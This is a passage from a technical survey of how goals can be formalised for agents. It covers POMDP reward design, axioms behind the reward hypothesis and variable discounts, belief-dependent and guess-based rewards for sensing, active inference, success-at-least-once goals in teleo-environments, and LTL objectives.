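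Abel and colleagues also tested a reward designed by their algorithm on a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. They ran Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, 50 times for 250 short episodes each. With the designed reward, Q-learning quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies, both very cautious near the fire. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not show that the designed reward is better, because they scored each run by how closely it matched the policies from which they had built that reward.

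A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In their example, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it, and in the second environment these effects are swapped. The task is to take the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2. The agent therefore ends up staying in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so a reward that depends only on the state can't work in both. But a POMDP's reward also depends on the action, so a reward of 1 for taking the right action in each state works in both.

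### Adding a record to the state

The clerk's goal depends on the order the clerk has used so far, which the two states leave out. A designer can add it by state augmentation, so that each state consists of the form on the desk and a record of the order used for the first date, which is "none", D or M. The clerk receives a reward of 1 for the first date, in either order, and 1 for each later date that matches the record. With a discount factor of 0.9, DD and MM are each worth 10, while DM and MD are each worth about 5.3. The record can be hidden from the clerk, because the belief update takes the clerk's own actions into account, and a clerk that updates correctly therefore always knows the record.

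The designer can build such a record in more than one way, and the choice matters once the clerk makes a mistake. Suppose the clerk has written D for a week and then writes M by accident. If the record holds the first date, the clerk does best to return to D. If the record holds the most recent date and the reward is for repeating it, the clerk does best to continue with M. If the clerk is rewarded only for a perfectly consistent run, nothing it does after the mistake affects its reward. The instruction to use the same order everywhere doesn't specify which of these the designer wants.

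Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general recipe for finding the smallest sufficient record. It treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same state of the environment and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. For the clerk who needs a perfect run, this leaves at most four versions of each form: no dates yet, only D, only M, and mixed. Pitis notes that the recipe may produce uncountably many states even if the environment has finitely many. Even a simple goal can need infinitely many states. For example, if the clerk's goal is to have used both orders equally often whenever the office happens to close, the record must hold the difference between the two counts, which can be any whole number.

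In a fixed environment, adding the record to the state increases the number of states. The clerk's two states become six, of which five can occur if form 1 always comes first, and an agent that learns by trial and error has to learn about each version of a form separately. A goal that refers to the last ten dates needs 1,024 versions of each form. If the agent has no memory and sees only the form, the designer can still keep the record elsewhere and compute the rewards from it. But the same date on the same form will then sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, for no reason the agent can detect.

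A designer can avoid this by rewarding only D instead of accepting either order. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that any single deterministic policy is easy to express, with a reward of 1 for the action it prescribes and −1 for any other. This is enough if the designer already knows an acceptable policy and nothing will change. It fails if form 2 turns out to accept only month-first dates. A clerk rewarded for D would still write D on form 1, so the forms would not match, whereas a clerk rewarded for consistency would write M on both.

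An observer who attributes a goal avoids these problems, because the hidden states are part of the interpretation. For example, a machine that sees which form it has might write D forever from one starting state and M forever from another. Without a record of the order in use among the hidden states, two of its internal states would stand for the same belief, certainty about which form is on the desk, yet give different outputs, which Biehl and Virgo's definition does not allow. With the record added, one internal state stands for the belief that the record is D and the other for the belief that it is M, and both outputs are optimal. This requires no extra memory, because the machine must already contain a physical trace of the order it is using in order to stick to it. The difficulty is that a machine that only ever writes D fits the goal of writing D as well as the goal of being consistent.

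### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward, and much of it rests on a claim that Richard Sutton, one of its founders, called the reward hypothesis: any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If this is right, a system that could maximise any reward could pursue any goal. But the claim is too vague to prove or refute until we specify what the reward may depend on. Every utility function over finite histories satisfies it if the reward may depend on the whole history, but the clerk's goal is a counterexample if the reward may depend only on the form and the order of the date.

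Bowling and colleagues made the claim precise by defining each phrase. A goal is a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. It doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines which histories can happen. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the goal ranks the first policy's distribution over histories at least as high as the second's. This covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. The reward r(t) and the discount γ(t) may both depend on the current step t. The hypothesis is that for every goal there are an r and a γ that rank all policies in the same way. This is the stronger of the demands on a formalism described earlier, since identifying the best policy is not enough.

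Under these definitions, the hypothesis holds for exactly those goals that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom fixes the ratio γ(t) between two strengths of preference, and it has to do so without using numbers for how good the histories are. For any step t and any two histories A and B, it requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries:

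- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

If γ(t) is 1, each lottery is a fair coin toss, and the agent must not care whether the step t delays history A or history B. To prove that this indifference yields a Markov reward, we take the utility function u that the first four axioms provide and set it to 0 for the empty history. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. If B is the empty history, the indifference means that u(t · A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the equation for a discounted sum of Markov rewards.

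The clerk's goal breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose a history has a utility of 1 if all its dates are in the same order and 0 otherwise. Let t be D on form 1, A be D on form 2, and B be M on form 2. A and B each have a utility of 1 on their own, since each contains only one date. The first lottery has an expected utility of 1, because both of its outcomes are consistent. The second has an expected utility of γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)), which is at most one half, so no value of γ(t) makes the agent indifferent between them. Making A better than B in itself would not help, because the clerk should still prefer B after M on form 1, and only a negative discount could reverse the preference.

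The axiom holds once each step includes the record. Writing M on form 2 with D on record is then a bad step, whatever came before it. Bowling and colleagues suggest a version of the axiom in which the designer may first add any finite record to the states of a POMDP. So whether the clerk's goal is a counterexample to the reward hypothesis depends on what counts as a step. The goal of using both orders equally often until the office closes is a harder case, because no finite record is enough.

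Aversion to risk can also make the past matter. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses 0 or 1, and its objective is the mean of the total minus a multiple of the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received gives a mean of 1 and no variance. If the multiple is above 2, the second policy is better, so the best choice depends on what the agent received. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the fifth axiom and propose adding the amount received to the state. But a penalty on variance also violates independence, because the variance of a mixture of lotteries is not the average of their variances. The designer must therefore also replace the penalty with an ordinary utility for the total, such as 0 for a total of 0, 1 for a total of 1 and a half for a total of 2.

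### Why the discount may depend on the step

Bowling and colleagues note that a constant discount can't describe a task that ends, since the discount must be positive until the end and then fall to 0. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh found a more general reason to let the discount vary. They add to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only memorylessness, which says that if one future is better than another, it remains better after any past that leads to the same state. Memorylessness allows more than a sum of Markov rewards. Each step has a reward and a positive multiplier m(t), which scales the value of everything that follows.

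Suppose wine at dinner is worth 1 and water 0, and a great concert afterwards is worth 10 and a good one 9. Wine dulls the senses, making either concert worth only a tenth as much. The great concert is better than the good one after either drink, so these preferences are memoryless. Yet the better drink followed by the better concert is worth only 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while water and the good concert are worth 9. To exclude such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, which implies that one can optimise each part of a run separately. A POMDP with a constant discount cannot represent these preferences either, unless the designer adds to the state whether the guest has had wine.

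Their strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, suits goals like winning at chess, where only the final position counts, but not gymnastics, where the whole performance does. Each condition gives the utility of a step t followed by a history h a different form:

| Condition added to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | Utility |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
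| Temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ | r(t) + γu(h) |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state), for some function φ |

The objective of an ordinary POMDP has a constant γ. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) = 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number. However, the original form of memorylessness rules out γ(t) = 0, because such a step makes all futures equally good. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) restate memorylessness so that each event either preserves all preferences about the future or removes them. They also drop continuity, which leads to rewards with several components ranked by priority.

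Pitis derives variable discounts differently. He ranks pairs of a state and a policy, because a trajectory alone leaves it unclear whether to judge an agent by what happened or by what it risked. He adds three axioms to his versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent must be indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour. Its ranking of plans must be the same before and after it takes an action. Following a policy for long enough must come arbitrarily close in value to following it forever. Together, the axioms give a reward and a positive discount for each state and action. The discount may exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the distant future counts for less and less.

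His example is a walker on a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path, who can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Walking forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. Jumping down immediately has a utility of 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and staying one step longer before jumping lowers these to 60 and 70. With a constant discount γ, the reward for a step must be 60 − 70γ on the high path and 70 − 80γ on the middle path. The reward is 10(1 − γ) higher on the middle path, so walking there forever must be better than walking on the high path forever, which contradicts the utilities of 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path.

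| Step | Reward and discount that fit every utility | Reward if the discount is always 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10, 0.9 | 10 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10, 0.9 | −10 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0, 0.875 | −2 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2, 0.9 | −2 |
| Stay high | 25, 0.5 | −3 |

A modeller can reproduce the variable discounts with a constant one by letting the walk end at random. With a constant discount of 0.9, a 44% chance of ending after each step on the high path has the same effect as a discount of 0.5 there, and a 3% chance reproduces the middle path's discount. But this changes the transition probabilities, which a designer can't do if the environment is fixed.

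The constant discount goes wrong only in how it ranks poor plans. With either set of rewards, the best plan is to jump down as soon as possible. Pitis proves that this is general. For any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have a best policy, and for any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a Markov reward that makes the same policy optimal:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)],

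where U* is the utility of following the best policy from then on. A designer whose agent may stop short of the optimum still has reason to worry about the reversed ranking. An observer of optimal behaviour does not, though the theorem also means that the behaviour alone can't reveal the discount factor if the observer may choose any rewards.

Pitis's theorem assumes that the agent can observe the state. In a POMDP, the same formula would assign a reward to each belief, and that reward need not be the average of any rewards for the hidden states.

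## The goal of finding something out

In the tiger problem, the agent listens because a report helps it choose a door. Suppose we remove the doors, so that its only task is to know where the tiger is. The agent is now a sensor watching a hidden state, left or right, that never changes. At each step it can look, which gives a report that is right 85% of the time, or rest, which gives no report. It should look until it knows where the tiger is, then rest.

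No reward on hidden states can express this goal. If b is the probability of left, the expected reward of an action a is

b R(left, a) + (1 − b) R(right, a),

which is a straight line in b. At b = 0.5 it equals the average of what the sensor would earn if it were certain of left and what it would earn if it were certain of right. If certainty earns 1 in either case, complete ignorance earns 1 too. Making one state worth more than the other doesn't help, because the sensor has no influence over which one holds. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, put it in terms of preference: such an agent does not prefer one state to another, as long as it knows which state it is in.

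No choice of rewards and discount factor makes the sensor look until it is certain and then rest. If a designer rewards the sensor for looking, it will keep looking after it is certain. A sensor that is certain of left has nothing more to learn, so resting is better only if R(left, rest) is greater than R(left, look). The same holds for right, so the reward for resting must be higher in both states. But neither action changes the state, so a sensor with these rewards does best by never looking.

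State augmentation would work, because the belief depends only on the history and the reward could be based on a record of the history kept in the state. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, reject this approach because the number of states explodes. They also explain why rewarding a simpler record may not capture the goal. An agent can find out where an object is without seeing it, by searching every other place, but it would then get no reward for having seen the object.

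Suppose a device looks until one side leads by two reports and then rests. An observer can interpret this device as optimal by including the reports so far in the hidden states and adding a reward for resting once the lead is two. But the goal in this interpretation is to have a lead of two, and the reward doesn't depend on where the tiger is.

### Rewards that depend on the belief

Araya-López and colleagues keep the rest of the POMDP and replace R(s, a) with a function ρ(b, a) of the belief and the action. They call the result a ρPOMDP. An ordinary POMDP is the special case in which ρ(b, a) is the average of R(s, a) over the belief. For the sensor, a natural choice is based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

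ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s),

where |S| is the number of states. With two states this is 0 at even odds, 0.53 at a belief of 0.9 and 1 at certainty. With a small charge for each look, the sensor stops looking once it is sure enough.

The change matters for the usual solution methods because most of them rely on the shape of the value function. With one step left in the tiger problem, the value of opening the right-hand door is a straight line in the belief, running from −100 when the tiger is certainly on the right to 10 when it is certainly on the left. Opening the left-hand door gives the mirror image of this line, and listening gives a flat line at −1. The value of a belief is the height of the highest line at that point. More steps add more lines, each for a different plan, but the number stays finite. A solver can therefore store the value function as a list of lines, or of planes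 if there are more than two states.

A function built in this way is convex, meaning it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function is still convex if ρ is. Convexity is a natural condition on a reward for knowledge, since it means that a report cannot lower the reward on average. If ρ is the highest of a finite set of lines, existing solvers need only a small change, though they must handle more lines at each step.

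Entropy is curved, and the exact formulas for the value function become unmanageable after a few steps. Araya-López and colleagues therefore replace the curve with a set of tangents below it. They prove that the resulting error in the value function is at most Cδᵅ/(1 − γ), where δ measures how widely the tangent points are spaced, and C and α depend on ρ. The proof needed some care because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite at certainty. Satsangi and colleagues find it odd that pure sensing looks like a special case of the general problem, and so should be no harder, yet writing down an entropy reward takes infinitely many straight lines.

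Unlike the reward in an ordinary POMDP, ρ rewards the sensor for being confident even when it is wrong. Suppose the sensor's camera breaks and produces random reports, which the sensor still treats as 85% reliable. After 100 reports, one answer will lead by about eight reports on average, and a lead of eight raises the sensor's belief in that answer above 0.99999. The sensor then earns almost the full reward, although it is wrong half the time.

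### Paying for a correct guess

The alternative is to keep the reward on hidden states and have the sensor guess the state. In a POMDP with information rewards, as Satsangi and colleagues describe it, each action combines an ordinary action, such as looking or resting, with a guess about the hidden state. The guess does not affect the state or the observations. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

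The best guess then has an expected reward of 0.5 at even odds, 0.9 at a belief of 0.9 and 1 at certainty. The expected reward for either guess alone is a straight line in the belief. But the sensor switches guesses at even odds, so its best expected reward follows the higher of the two lines and is lower at even odds than the average of its values at the two certainties. The rewards also depend on the actual state. With the broken camera, the expected reward based on the sensor's belief would be almost 1 per guess, but the actual average would be 0.5. A designer who tracked the rewards could notice the difference.

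The designer can choose other rewards. If a wrong guess has a reward of −9 and the sensor may decline to guess, guessing is worthwhile only when the sensor's belief in its guess is above 0.9.

| Belief in the likelier state | Entropy reward | Guess earns 1 or 0 | Guess earns 1 or −9, or the sensor declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0 |
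| 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same report can have a different value under each of these rewards. At a belief of 0.9, one contrary report would lower the belief only to 0.61, so the sensor's guess would stay the same. If the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, a single further report has no value, because the expected reward is 0.9 with or without it. Under the entropy reward, that report is worth 0.15 on average. Looking at least twice still has value under the 1-or-0 reward, because two contrary reports would change the sensor's guess.

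Satsangi and colleagues prove that rewards for guesses and belief-dependent rewards are equivalent when ρ is the maximum of a finite set of lines. To convert ρ into rewards for guesses, the designer creates one guess for each line. The guess's reward in each state is the height of its line where that state is certain. Every policy then has the same value at every belief as before. The conversion also works in reverse, provided that the agent always makes the guess with the highest expected reward. Adding guesses doesn't make the problem much harder to solve. A guess affects only the reward, so a solver can choose it separately from the ordinary action instead of considering every combination.

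An entropy reward fits this scheme only in the limit, as a reward for guesses with infinitely many guesses to choose from. With two tangents, at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, the reward is about −0.36 for a right guess and −1.20 for a wrong one, which are the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3. Each additional tangent adds a possible guess. If the sensor can report any probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state, it does best to report its actual belief. Its expected reward is then exactly the negative of the entropy.

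Simple rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one can be a poor substitute for negative entropy. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) shows that with n possible answers, and after subtracting a constant from the reward, the expected reward falls short of the negative entropy by at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1. For two answers this maximum gap is 0.31, while the entropy ranges from 0 to 0.69. For a hundred answers it is 3.6, while the entropy ranges from 0 to 4.6. In both cases the gap is largest when the agent is certain of the answer.

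Their approach spares the agent from computing beliefs. They train two neural networks together, one that chooses which sensors to consult and another that guesses the answer, such as where a person is in a shopping mall. The training requires examples with the correct answers, which someone has to collect first.

Some goals about knowledge can't be expressed by rewarding an agent for guesses. The expected reward for each guess is linear in the agent's belief, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so rewards for guesses can't reproduce a reward that isn't convex. In *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021), for example, an agent must locate a visitor and receives 1 whenever its highest probability for any location exceeds a threshold, and otherwise 0. If the threshold is 0.95, a belief of 0.97 earns 1. But 0.97 is midway between 0.94, which earns 0, and 1, which earns 1,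 so a convex reward could be at most one half there. An agent rewarded for guesses can also ignore what it knows, so knowing less never increases its expected reward. Rewarding guesses therefore fails too if the agent should learn as little as possible, or should balance what it learns against someone's privacy.

Belief-dependent rewards can express all of these goals, but a solver cannot rely on tangents when ρ is not convex. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* instead samples possible futures, which requires no condition on ρ. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) finds that if the reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the belief, the value function has the same property. A reward for staying close to even odds meets this condition, but the threshold reward does not, because it jumps from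 0 to 1.

Veiga and Renoux's survey *From Reactive to Active Sensing* (2023) states that traditional Markov models cannot reward an agent for its knowledge. This is true if the sensor has only its original two actions. If the designer may add guesses as actions, it is true only of goals that are not convex or that would need infinitely many guesses. But an observer who attributes a goal to a machine cannot add guesses as freely as a designer can, because Biehl and Virgo's definition requires the ascribed actions to match the machine's real outputs. A sensor that only switches a camera on and off makes no guesses for the observer to interpret.

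### Goals as probability distributions

Active inference, which appeared earlier as an account of physical systems, is also a theory of how to choose actions, and it has a value for knowledge built in. Levine presents it as the view of agency from neuroscience, alongside the view from economics and game theory, in which an agent is the utility maximiser already described. In active inference, an agent is an active predictor. It has the same kind of world-model as the utility maximiser, but because exact updating often takes too much computation, it adopts the best approximation from a limited family of beliefs. Instead of a utility function, it has a goal distribution g, which assigns each observation the probability that the agent would like it to have.

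The active predictor chooses a policy with a low expected free energy:

F(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(oₜ)] − Σₜ I(sₜ; oₜ),

where oₜ is the observation and sₜ the hidden state at step t, both as the agent's own model predicts them under the policy π.

The surprise of an observation, −log g(o), is large if the goal distribution gives that observation a low probability. The first term therefore adds up how far the agent expects its observations to depart from its goal. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is surprising under this distribution, so the creature puts on a coat.

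I(sₜ; oₜ) is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, or how much the agent expects the observation to reduce the entropy of its belief about the state. The formula subtracts this term, so an informative policy has a lower expected free energy.

Taking logarithms turns a goal distribution into a utility function. If u(τ) = Σₜ log g(oₜ), minimising the first term alone is the same as maximising expected utility. For example, if the goal distribution gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, their utilities are −0.11 and −2.30. Conversely, any bounded utility u(o) on observations corresponds to a goal distribution proportional to exp(u(o)). The first term can therefore express exactly the same preferences about observations as a sum of rewards for observations.

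Ordinary reward lacks the information term. Levine calls this term a second kind of preference, for what the agent learns rather than what happens in the world. It expresses the sensor's goal without guesses or a separate reward on beliefs. Suppose the sensor receives a report of left or right when it looks and a blank screen when it rests, and the goal distribution makes the blank screen 1.1 times as probable as either report. Each look then loses log₂ 1.1, or 0.14 bits, in the first term. It gains 0.39 bits in the second term when the odds are even, 0.21 when one side leads by one report, and 0.05 when the lead is two. If the sensor considers only one step at a time, it looks until one side leads by two reports and then rests.

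The goal distribution also determines how much weight the agent gives to information. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility, but in active inference it cuts the weight of the information term, relative to utility, to a tenth. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) use this to connect active inference with ordinary reward, giving each state s a preferred probability proportional to exp(βR(s)). As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the states with the highest reward. The action sequences that minimise expected free energy then also maximise expected reward, and the remaining terms only decide between sequences with equal expected reward.

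Their expected free energy is not quite the same as Levine's, because the preferences concern hidden states. It is the sum of two terms:

- risk, the divergence of the states that the agent predicts from the states that it prefers;
- ambiguity, the average entropy of the observation when the state is known.

Active inference expresses the goal of finding something out only if the preferences are about observations. Suppose the sensor has no preference among states, including whether the camera is on. The risk is then the same whether it looks or rests. The ambiguity is 0.61 bits if it looks, because the report is right 85% of the time, and 0 if it rests, because the screen is always blank. The sensor therefore does best to leave the camera off and learn nothing. With Levine's formula and no preference among observations, it does best to look.

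### The dark room

A well-known objection to active inference is that an agent that minimised surprise relative to its own predictions would find the most predictable place it could, such as a dark, quiet room, and stay there. Levine reports the standard reply that the agent instead measures surprise against its goal distribution, and also values information. The creature with a goal of 37°C will leave a dark room that is too cold, however well it can predict the cold. If it doesn't know what is outside, the value of finding out gives it another reason to leave.

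The reply succeeds, but it depends mostly on the goal distribution. Once the creature knows its surroundings thoroughly, it can't learn anything by going elsewhere, so only its preferences can get it out of the room. Someone has to supply those preferences, just as the designer of a POMDP has to supply the rewards, because they don't follow from the creature's predictions.

The information term can also keep an agent in one place. If a screen shows the result of a new coin toss every second, and the results are part of the hidden state, each look gives the agent one bit of information, however long it has been watching. An agent with no strong preferences could watch forever. A reward maximiser would ignore the screen unless the tosses were relevant to its rewards.

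### Curiosity as a goal and as a shortcut

Whether an agent that watches the coin is making a mistake depends on what the information term is for. One answer is that it makes the agent curious as a shortcut for planning. The Bellman equation already values information by exactly how much it improves later decisions, but calculating that value requires planning for every possible observation. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation, because it values information directly, one step ahead.

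The tiger problem shows why an agent might need the substitute. Suppose the agent must open a door by the second step. Listening and then opening the door opposite the reported tiger is worth −1 − 6.5 = −7.5. But if the agent compares only fixed sequences of actions, such as "listen, then open the right-hand door", the report can't affect which door it opens. Every sequence that starts with listening is then worth −46, while opening a door at once is worth −45, so the agent has no reason to listen unless it values information separately.

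Standard active inference compares fixed sequences of actions. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, even in the limit of large β, this method is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, works out the best later action for each situation that may arise. It maximises reward over any finite number of steps if its beliefs are exact. An agent that can plan this way, and whose only goal is reward, does not need a bonus for information.

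The other answer is that knowledge can be the goal itself. Araya-López and colleagues argue that designers sometimes separate finding things out from using what is found. This is their reply to the argument that information is always a means, so that any well-defined problem should be an ordinary POMDP. One of their examples is surveillance, where the designer may not know what the system will find or how anyone should react to it. Satsangi and colleagues add that someone outside the model may make the decision, such as a human operator who watches for suspicious activity. The system's whole task is then to gain knowledge, even if the operator uses that knowledge only as a means.

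Human behaviour doesn't settle the question. Da Costa and colleagues cite experiments in which people explore, both randomly and deliberately, and keep their options open. They conclude that people are not pure reward maximisers, but acknowledge that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so someone who cares only about reward has reason to explore too. A better test would be whether people seek information that comes too late to use. After the last decision, a reward maximiser wouldn't give up any reward to learn what was behind the other door, but someone who valued knowledge for its own sake might.

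For a designer, the two answers are closer than they seem. If the operator's choices are known, each can serve as one of the sensor's guesses, with a reward equal to its value to the operator in each state. Suppose the reward is −1 for calling a guard and −20 for missing an intruder. The operator should call whenever the probability of an intruder is above 0.05, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 matters only because it affects how likely further reports are to bring the probability below 0.05. An entropy reward would favor moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 even when this couldn't affect the operator's choice, which makes sense only if the designer doesn't know how the operator will use the answer.

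## The goal of succeeding at least once, or of never failing

In a discounted sum of rewards, every success adds to the total, so an agent that has already succeeded has reason to try again. Many goals are not like that. Someone looking for a lost key wants to find it once. Someone defusing a bomb must make no mistakes, and being careful after the first mistake doesn't help.

### Teleo-environments

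McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, define a goal as maximising the probability that success occurs at least once. Like Biehl and Virgo, they ask when an observer may treat a system as an agent, but they look only at how its outputs depend on its inputs, not at its internal states. The observer proposes a teleo-environment, an assumed environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor values. At each step, the teleo-environment also produces a signal of success or no success, which the system doesn't receive. If the system's behaviour is optimal for this goal in the teleo-environment, the observer may attribute the goal to it, along with the belief that its surroundings work like the teleo-environment.

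Suppose that success occurs on the first step with probability 0.9, whatever the agent does. If it occurs, the agent enters world X, where only action A brings a second success. If it doesn't, the agent enters world Y, where only action B brings success. The sensor values are the same in both worlds, so the agent can't tell which one it is in.

An agent that wants as many successes as possible should take A, because it is probably in X. Its expected number of successes is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, compared with 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 for B. But an agent that wants at least one success should take B. It has already succeeded if it is in X, so its choice matters only in Y, where B succeeds and A does not. B therefore gives at least one success with probability 1, and A with probability 0.9.

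### Updating as if success had not occurred

The probability S of at least one success has two parts:

S = Pr(success now) + Pr(no success now) × S′

where S′ is the probability of a later success if there is none now. The agent's later actions can change only S′. It should therefore continue in whatever way would be best if it knew that it had not yet succeeded, even if it has probably succeeded already.

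McGregor and colleagues call the matching belief update value-laden filtering. (Filtering means updating a belief about a changing state step by step.) Besides the action a and the observation o, value-laden filtering conditions on there having been no success:

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) Pr(s′, o, no success | s, a)

In the example, the ordinary update gives X a probability of 0.9. Value-laden filtering gives X a probability of 0 and Y a probability of 1, which makes B the obvious choice.

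The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that an optimal policy for a teleo-environment remains optimal, after each step, for the environment updated in this way. If some other continuation did better, splicing it into the original policy would raise S, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

With ordinary updating, an optimal policy may stop looking optimal. In a worked example from the same paper, the agent succeeds with probability 3/4 at each step if it has made no earlier wrong moves. The right move is 0 until the first success and 1 afterwards, and a wrong move rules out success at all later steps. An agent that always plays 0 succeeds at least once with probability 1. After one step, the ordinary update gives a probability of 3/4 that the agent has already succeeded. If it now set out to achieve a new success,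 switching to 1 would give it a probability of 15/16, compared with 13/16 for staying with 0. But switching would lower its probability of at least one success over the whole run from 1 to 15/16.

Ordinary updating works again if successes after the first are removed. McGregor and colleagues replace the teleo-environment with one that behaves identically, including its sensor values, except that no success can follow the first. They call this single-success truncation, and it leaves every policy's probability of at least one success unchanged. In the first example, the agent can now assign probability 0.9 to being in X and still choose B, because A can no longer bring success in X. In a POMDP, this amounts to adding one bit to the state to record whether success has occurred, and rewarding only the first success.

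An agent that always takes B can therefore be described either as certain that it is in Y or as believing that it is probably in X, where it has nothing left to do. McGregor and colleagues accept both descriptions. For these transition probabilities, only the second would satisfy Biehl and Virgo's consistency equation, because the equation requires ordinary updating.

The variable discounts of Bowling and colleagues can also express the goal of succeeding at least once. Suppose a step with a success has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, and every other step has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. The total is then 1 if success ever occurs and 0 otherwise. Because everything after a success is multiplied by 0, the agent can leave worlds it reaches through success out of its calculations, as value-laden filtering does.

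McGregor and colleagues expect similar results for an agent that wants never to fail. Such an agent should act as if it had not failed yet, because after one failure it can't achieve its goal. This can have unwelcome effects. Suppose the first step has a 0.9 probability of causing a failure and leading to state X, where only action A avoids a second failure. Otherwise it leads to state Y, where only action B avoids a first failure.

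| Action | Probability of never failing | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The agent takes B, which will probably cause a second failure, for a small chance of never failing at all. If a second failure would do further harm, the designer should penalise each failure instead.

### What discounting does to these goals

Rewarding only the first success can still rank plans wrongly if the POMDP has a discount factor below 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, a certain success after ten steps scores 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. A 90% chance of success after one step, with no second chance, scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. An agent that maximizes discounted reward therefore takes the 90% chance, although the other plan is certain to succeed.

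A discount factor closer to 1 only postpones this reversal. Guaranteed success after n steps scores γⁿ, and a probability p of success after one step scores pγ. For any γ and p between 0 and 1, the first score falls below the second once n is large enough.

| Discount factor | Delay at which certain success scores less than a 90% chance after one step | The same for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
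| 0.99 | 12 steps | 3 steps |
| 0.999 | 107 steps | 12 steps |

For an agent that should never fail, discounting makes postponing a failure for long enough almost as good as preventing it. Suppose a failure has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is again 0.95. The agent then prefers a certain failure after a hundred steps, which scores about −0.006, to a 1% risk of failure after one step, which scores −0.0095.

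These rankings would be correct if the run had a 5% chance of ending at every step. The slow plan would then succeed only 59.9% of the time, and a failure a hundred steps away would probably never happen. If there is no such risk, the discount factor has changed the goal.

In a finite environment whose state the agent can see, there is always some discount factor close enough to 1 that the best discounted policy is also the one most likely to succeed. But how close it has to be depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know them can't tell whether 0.999 is enough.

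### Eventually, always and infinitely often

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express these goals without rewards or discounts. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 to specify how systems should behave. A formula combines statements about the current state with operators such as F for "eventually" and G for "always". The first three examples below are standard control tasks, written as formulas in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021).

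| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F goal | eventually | a car reaches its goal |
| G up | always | a pole on a moving cart never falls over |
| F G up | always, from some time on | a pendulum swings up and then stays up |
| G F charged | infinitely often | a robot never stops coming back to its charger |

An infinite run either satisfies a formula or violates it, and the agent's objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. This is the same as maximising expected utility when each complete run has utility 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

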